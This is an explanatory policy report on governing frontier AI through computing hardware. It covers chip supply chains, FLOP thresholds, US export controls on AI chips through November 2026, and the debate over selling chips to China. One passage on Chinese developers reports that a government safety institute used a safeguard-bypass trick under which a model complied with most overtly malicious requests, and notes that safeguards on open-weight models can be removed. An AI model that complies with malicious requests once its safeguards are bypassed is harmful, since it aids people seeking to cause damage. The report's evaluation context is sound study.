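# Governing frontier AI through computing hardware: export controls, conditional access to chips, and the case for equal terms

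## Why computing hardware can be used to govern AI

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware to observe, limit or set conditions on artificial intelligence (AI) development. "Compute" means both the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. The most capable AI models need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and only a handful of companies can make those chips, the memory they use or the machinery that produces them. A government with authority over one of these companies can decide who gets chips and on what terms. The United States has used this power since October 2022, mainly to keep advanced chips from China.

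### What AI chips do

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend, is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at the same time. Each of these is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000, can do up to roughly 10^15 FLOPs per second.

The chips are used for training and inference. Training creates a model. The chips run text or other data through it, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) a little each time, for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), whose *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* set out the fullest case for compute governance, a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips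 for inference. But serving millions of users takes many thousands, and across the industry more compute goes to running models than to training them.

Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy. The largest known training run was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that it took about 5×10^26 FLOP. One H100 running at a realistic speed would need about 40,000 years to do that much computation. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, which usually sit close together on a very fast network because they have to exchange intermediate results constantly.

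A developer also can't simply use fewer chips and train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are probably a bad investment, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. Frontier developers are on course to reach that limit around 2027. After that, larger runs will need more chips or better ones.

In September 2024, the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips. By late May 2026, the largest was Meta's Prometheus site, with the power of about 760,000. Epoch AI estimates that this maximum doubles every seven months. These figures are in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak speed so that different makes can be added together.

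### Who makes them

Production starts with design, where the American company Nvidia leads. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of those chips and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design their own chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, explains that a cutting-edge design takes a year or longer to finish. The finished design is a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout.

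Most designers then send those files to Taiwan. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips on thin discs of silicon. It is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its capacity remains in Taiwan.

The most expensive part of the finished product is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. HBM was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in the whole chain in late 2025. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. SK hynix took 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 33%, according to Kwon (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung then moved ahead in the third quarter.

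TSMC and the memory makers depend in turn on equipment suppliers. Supply is most concentrated in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all enforced the same rule, it would cover almost every advanced AI chip outside China.

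China has its own, much smaller supply chain, in which Huawei designs chips, SMIC fabricates them and CXMT makes memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Ascend chips are also much slower, so Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Memory is the main constraint. Chinese claims of a breakthrough in EUV lithography attracted attention in October 2026, but ASML is still far ahead (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

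Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties set compute apart from the other ingredients of AI: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They rate each ingredient and the resulting trained model as follows.

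| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. Each covers the area of several football fields, draws as much power as a town and needs visible cooling plant. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the cooling equipment and some company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders cannot see what work the chips are doing, however, and most data centres also run ordinary computing. A determined government could also put a data centre underground, at a cost.

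Chips are excludable, meaning that their owner can keep others from using them. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and while one customer uses it nobody else can. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone who downloads a paper can copy it for almost nothing, and no authority can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A model's weights are also files. A company can keep them secret, but thieves may take them, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download and run. Chips can be smuggled, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. But each smuggled chip is still one object in one place, while copies of a leaked model can spread around the world within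 a day.

Concentrated production strengthens the other advantages of governing AI through hardware, because chips can be counted or stopped at a few factories. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats the narrow supply chain as an asset and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep it narrow. But a country that is cut off has a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance.

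### Counting the compute in a training run

Quantifiability has the most direct use in law, because it lets a regulator write a rule with a number in it. The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer gets in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

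A training run the size of Grok 4's, 5×10^26 FLOP, would need about 161,000 chips if each had a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at 40% utilisation for 90 days (illustrative values, not xAI's own). Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so each chip contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1×10^21 FLOP. Dividing the total by this gives the number of chips.

A smaller cluster can reach the same total by running for longer. Under the same assumptions, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would take about six months if the whole site were used for one run, and longer in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, would need less than two weeks. Horinger has 7% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Rules based on cluster size would therefore apply to different developers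 than rules based on run size.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the largest known training run, at 161,000 chips, would have occupied less than 1% of the world's stock. OpenAI alone had the use of about 1.7 million. The five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and the rest went to uses such as recommending videos and serving smaller models. Knowing who owns chips considerably narrows the search for frontier training, but isn't enough to locate it.

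The European Union and the United States have both adopted compute thresholds, which are rules that apply when training a model takes more than a set number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The cluster in the example would exceed the European threshold in under two days.

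### Where compute misleads

A threshold in FLOP is a proxy for what a model can do. The proxy has mostly worked, since models with more training compute have been more capable. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But the link between compute and capability is loose, and in several respects it is weakening.

Algorithms improve, so a given level of capability needs less compute every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this by placing models on a common scale of capability and identifying those that reached a given level with less training compute than any earlier model. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement falls threefold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 10^25 in two years, below the old American threshold. Whoever sets a threshold has to keep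 lowering it to catch the same capability, and each reduction brings in more developers, including smaller ones.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. In this stage of training the model attempts problems, and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) notes that the field has no standard recipe for it, unlike the earlier stage in which a model learns from text. The paper fits the share of problems a model solves, R, to an S-shaped curve in the compute spent, C:

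R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain is reached, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Two developers can use the same amount of compute, C, and get quite different models if their methods differ in A or B, so a regulator who sees only C cannot tell the models apart.

There are signs of this in aggregate data. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If training compute stayed on its earlier trend, something else caused the acceleration. But that trend is hard to confirm, because Epoch AI has had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025.

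Developers and users can also improve a model's answers after training by spending more compute, either by having it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, but the claim that inference compute can replace some training compute is well supported. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a model's measured performance depends on how much inference compute the testers allow, and warns that an apparent plateau may come from the test's own time limits. Neither the European nor the American threshold imposes any duty based on inference compute.

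This is a weakness of training thresholds more than of governing AI through hardware. Heavy inference also runs on AI chips in large data centres, so a government that controls the supply of chips can limit both training and heavy inference. Small-scale use escapes this control, such as a downloaded model running on a few dozen chips, or a narrow system, for example in biology, that is dangerous without being large. At the frontier, compute is therefore most useful as a first filter for identifying the few developers whose models deserve a closer look.

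### Who does the looking

Safety institutes, which are government or government-backed bodies that test advanced models, take this closer look. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first ones in late 2023, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one, in the US Commerce Department, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff examine models, sometimes before release, for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Neither institute began with the legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so both relied on voluntary agreements for access.

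China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, which began work in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing Chinese institutions, not an agency. It says it represents China in dealings with similar bodies abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* In July 2026 it organised a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on evaluation and standards for frontier AI, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says CnAISDA has leading experts but sees obstacles to their gaining influence. CnAISDA cannot order a Chinese developer to do anything. That power lies with state bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which since 2023 has required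 security assessments for generative AI services that could sway public opinion.

Governments that control chips can require developers to open their models to testing, which the institutes that run the tests have had to request. Much of the debate over compute is about how governments should use this power. Some American policymakers and analysts want to deny China advanced chips to keep its developers behind. Others want to sell China the chips because they think the United States is better off if China depends on American hardware than if it builds its own. Another proposal would give developers large amounts of compute only if they accept safety duties, such as letting an institute test their models. Some also want Washington and Beijing to agree on equal limits, with the same inspections for developers in both countries.

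## How US export controls on AI chips work

All of these proposals start from existing US export controls. Companies can export most American goods without a licence, but they need one to send listed items to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issues these licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change its rules without prior notice or public comment, and BIS has changed its AI chip rules many times since October 2022.

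### One shipment through the rules

Suppose a Chinese internet company orders servers for a data centre near Beijing. The servers use Nvidia's H200 chip, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia designed the chips in California, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese contractor assembled the servers.

US law applies to these servers even if they never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under American export controls if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Every leading chip factory uses American machines and most designers use American software, so the rule covers practically all advanced AI chips. TSMC has a strong reason to comply, because it could lose access to those machines after a serious breach. The version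 of the rule for AI chips applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the changes, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The exporter then has to classify the goods. AI chips come under entry 3A090 of the US control list, and servers that contain them under 4A090. The main test is a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which took its present form in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

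TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels this out. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds without the doubling Nvidia advertises for calculations in which half the numbers are zero.

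| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the stricter category, 3A090.a. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Buyers could get around a limit based on TPP alone by combining many small chips, so BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is in the stricter category if its density is 5.92 or more. A milder category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

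Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay below these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. Dividing that by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2.

Once the exporter knows the category, a licence requirement can arise from the destination, the buyer or the use. The servers in the example need a licence because of their destination: China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Sending them to the same company's data centre in Norway would also require a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 the requirement has applied to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it operates. Exports to firms on the Entity List, BIS's trade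 blacklist, also need a licence, as do exports for some military uses.

The seller applies for the licence. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and the officials follow the review policy the regulations set for each kind of case. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant shows a compelling reason. Under "case-by-case review", they have no default answer. For H200s going to China, BIS moved from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026.

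### From the first rule to the Diffusion Rule

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered chips that had both a processing performance score of at least 4,800, by much the same formula, and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS included connection speed because large training runs depend on it. The rule applied to Nvidia's A100, which had a score of 4,992 and a connection of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but much the same processing power, and legally sold them to China.

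In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and introduced performance density, which ended sales of both chips. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including the Gulf states, because it feared diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer or country not permitted to have them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but faster memory. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model. Under a rule based on TPP alone, the H20 therefore counted as a weak chip, although it was quite good for inference.

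The Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world in its last days in office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. Most other countries each had a standard import limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. China and other embargoed countries stayed under the presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced models for the first time.

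Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took eighteen months. The old rule remained in the regulations, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

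Some of this confusion came from how BIS had drafted the Diffusion Rule. It had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies outside China into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS then declined to enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the 2023 one had lapsed too. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it said the 2023 requirement had not lapsed but told bona fide data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice. Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department's long delay in repealing and replacing the rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

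### Revenue shares and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published limits. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a single company about a particular product or customer, without changing the general rule. The administration reversed its decision in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. No regulation set out this arrangement, and it was legally questionable because the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

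President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. The terms for licences followed in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. Case-by-case review is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The memory ceiling covers what TPP misses in chips like the H20. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fit under both limits, while the B200 exceeds both. The exporter also has to certify, among other things, that:

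- American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale, and production for China will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users
- total exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no such user will have remote access to them
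- the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has given BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, or with parent companies there
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States to confirm the chips' specifications.

If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Officials can still refuse a licence even if the conditions are met. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

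The government collects the 25% through an import tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January. This rule does not mention it. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, and the laboratory must do its tests there, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country before they go to China. Charging the tariff when they enter avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes.

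The relaxation also depends on where the chips are going. A Chinese company may be able to get H200s for a data centre in China, but an application to send the same chips to its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could, however, rent chips abroad instead of owning them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented the capacity to large Chinese technology firms, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes.

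BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, mainly to close this route, and it took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre anywhere abroad that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

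A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At the speed and utilisation assumed for the training run in the previous section, 760 H100s would take more than a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The limit therefore applies to operations much smaller than frontier training, including data centres that only run finished models for Chinese customers.

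According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has tried to prevent evasion in several ways. An operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because data centres count as one if they share resources and balance their workloads. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. Chips built into a larger foreign-made product remain controlled, because BIS has ruled out the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

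Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. These systems use a large share of AI chips, so Chinese internet companies keep access to much foreign compute. The effect of the licence requirement therefore depends largely on how well BIS can distinguish recommender systems from other uses.

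The rule separately names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a high risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of the five, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other senior officials. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

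The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. A 30-day grace period covers some shipments already in transit.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). Normally BIS drafts chip rules and other departments comment. TechSpot reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the procedure unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. The rule came out as Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi Jinping, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a woman who had worked at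 Megaspeed.

A week later BIS put Megaspeed itself on the Entity List, with six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that four agencies wanted to list Megaspeed but the Commerce Department did not. The listing cuts the company off from American-made semiconductors, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). The legal basis for the listing is a "significant risk" of diversion, and BIS did not find that diversion had taken place, according to *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

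To limit evasion, BIS also expanded the Entity List's restrictions in September 2025 to cover companies at least half owned by listed firms, but in November 2025 it suspended the change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that BIS hasn't listed by name, unless another control applies. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January, so its details may change.

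### Chipmaking equipment and the allies

Controls on finished chips would matter much less if China could make equivalent ones. The October 2022 rule therefore also required licences for equipment going to Chinese plants that make advanced logic or memory chips, and barred American citizens and residents from helping those plants without a licence.

The United States could not effectively restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment alone. American companies make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, but Japanese companies compete with them in several of these steps, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Without allied controls, Chinese buyers could have replaced some American machines with foreign ones. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in early 2023 to restrict exports under their own laws. Japan's controls took effect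 that July and cover 23 kinds of equipment. The Dutch controls followed in September and cover ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV). ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government has withheld a licence.

BIS widened the equipment controls in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule added eight entries to the control list and revised eight more, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These entries cover chipmaking equipment, its software, and high-bandwidth memory, the component that now limits Huawei's output most. The rule also applied American law to more foreign-made equipment, but exempted equipment from countries with comparable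 controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. How tight the controls are therefore still depends partly on those two governments, which decide what their own companies may export. South Korea did not get this exemption, and its memory makers, Samsung and SK hynix, need an American licence to send high-bandwidth memory to China.

Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) places this rule in a series that ran into early 2025. By then BIS was also concerned that Chinese designers could avoid the equipment controls by having TSMC make their chips. In January 2025 it told foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer has American approval, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer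 than 30 billion transistors, too few for a powerful AI chip. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The November 2026 rule leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

### What a Chinese buyer has to promise

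None of these controls requires a Chinese buyer to meet an AI safety standard. The H200 rule regulates the buyer's conduct in the most detail, and its conditions concern the physical security of the chips and who uses them. A Chinese developer could meet these conditions without testing its models for dangerous abilities or letting any safety institute examine them.

Two of the conditions apply to trained models. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that weights trained on them will go only to parties named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees otherwise. It must also verify that military and other barred users will not get remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. Read literally, the restriction on weights would stop a Chinese cloud company's customer from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s. This could keep a dangerous model from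 spreading, but the restriction would apply to harmless models too.

Under the November 2026 rule, whether a customer needs a licence depends on where its parent company is and how much compute the customer gets. BIS justifies the rule by citing the military and intelligence uses of advanced AI, such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A Chinese company that had submitted its models to outside testing would need the same licence as one that had refused. Officials could perhaps consider such testing in a case-by-case review, but BIS has announced no standard for doing so.

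The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to offering chips in return for good conduct. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, one of its aims was to give access to advanced models and large chip clusters to those willing to accept "safety and security mitigations". These were mainly measures to protect chips and model weights from theft and diversion. Chinese companies could not qualify no matter how good their protections were, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before most of its requirements took effect.

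## The case for denying China advanced chips, and the case for selling them

The January 2026 rule lets Nvidia apply to sell China its H200 chips, but not its newer Blackwell chips. The rule is a compromise between those who want to deny China advanced chips and those who want to sell them. Washington could adopt either side's policy without Beijing's agreement.

### Four arguments for denial

The most detailed case for denial from a frontier developer is *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *2028* describes two scenarios for that year. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it has not tightened them and the lead is only a few months.

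Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that selling H200s to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In a September essay on slowing AI down, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The November rule on remote access has since met part of that request.

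Members of both parties in Congress support denying China advanced chips. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of raising profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced several export control bills. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026).

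Some of these supporters worry mainly about what the Chinese state would do with better AI. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that capable AI may remove that limit. It points to the use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang. It also says that the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone in the United States had a comparable tool for defence.

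Chip controls would affect these uses unevenly. An army that wants to run a trained model for planning or drones can find the few dozen chips it needs even in a small national supply. Denying chips is more likely to slow mass surveillance, which requires a lot of inference, and to keep China from being first to develop a new capability, which requires frontier training.

Another argument is that a large American lead would give companies and governments more time for safety work. Anthropic says that when Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies feel pressure to release products without proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing the race.

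Denying China chips might also limit the number of frontier developers, each of which could skip a safety test, lose control of a model or have it stolen. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, soon after DeepSeek became widely known, Amodei counted three to five companies in the United States and one in China that could make frontier or near-frontier models. He said that whether the Chinese company stayed on the list depended on how many chips it could get.

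Anthropic considers Chinese developers a particular risk. It says that as of 2025 only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations, and none had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

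Chinese developers do have legal duties, however. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a registration system that requires them to document the sources of their training data and pass tests covering 31 listed risks. But these tests assess content, so they do little to address Anthropic's complaint about weapons. A bigger problem for the argument is that American companies would still be competing with one another if China were denied chips.

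The fourth argument is that denying China chips strengthens the United States' bargaining position. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give the United States "significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance and other matters. Supporters compare this to arms control, in which a state gives up weapons as part of a treaty, not before talks begin. On this view, Beijing will accept limits on AI only if it expects to lose a race without them, and selling the chips first would leave the United States with nothing to offer in exchange.

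This last argument conflicts with some of the others, because chips are useful in a negotiation only if Washington is willing to supply them in return for something. Someone who wants to keep them from the Chinese army and police permanently, or who agrees with Scott about throwing away the key, cannot make that offer.

### How much difference sales would make

All four arguments assume that chips are what holds China back. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* gives the most detailed estimate of how much sales would matter. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants the United States to keep as large a lead as possible, published it in December 2025, just before Trump approved H200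 sales. Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200, was still important at the time, as 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips.

IFP calculates a ratio:

US advantage = computing power the US gets from AI chips made in 2026 ÷ computing power China gets from AI chips made in 2026

IFP first assumes that China neither imports nor smuggles in chips and gets only those its own factories make. The United States then has 21 to 49 times as much computing power. The range is wide because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers (FP4), while Hopper chips and Huawei's Ascends need at least 8 bits. Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, the B300, is three times as fast in FP4 as in 8-bit numbers. But less precise numbers cause more errors, and when IFP wrote, developers were not yet using FP4 to get this speedup in training.

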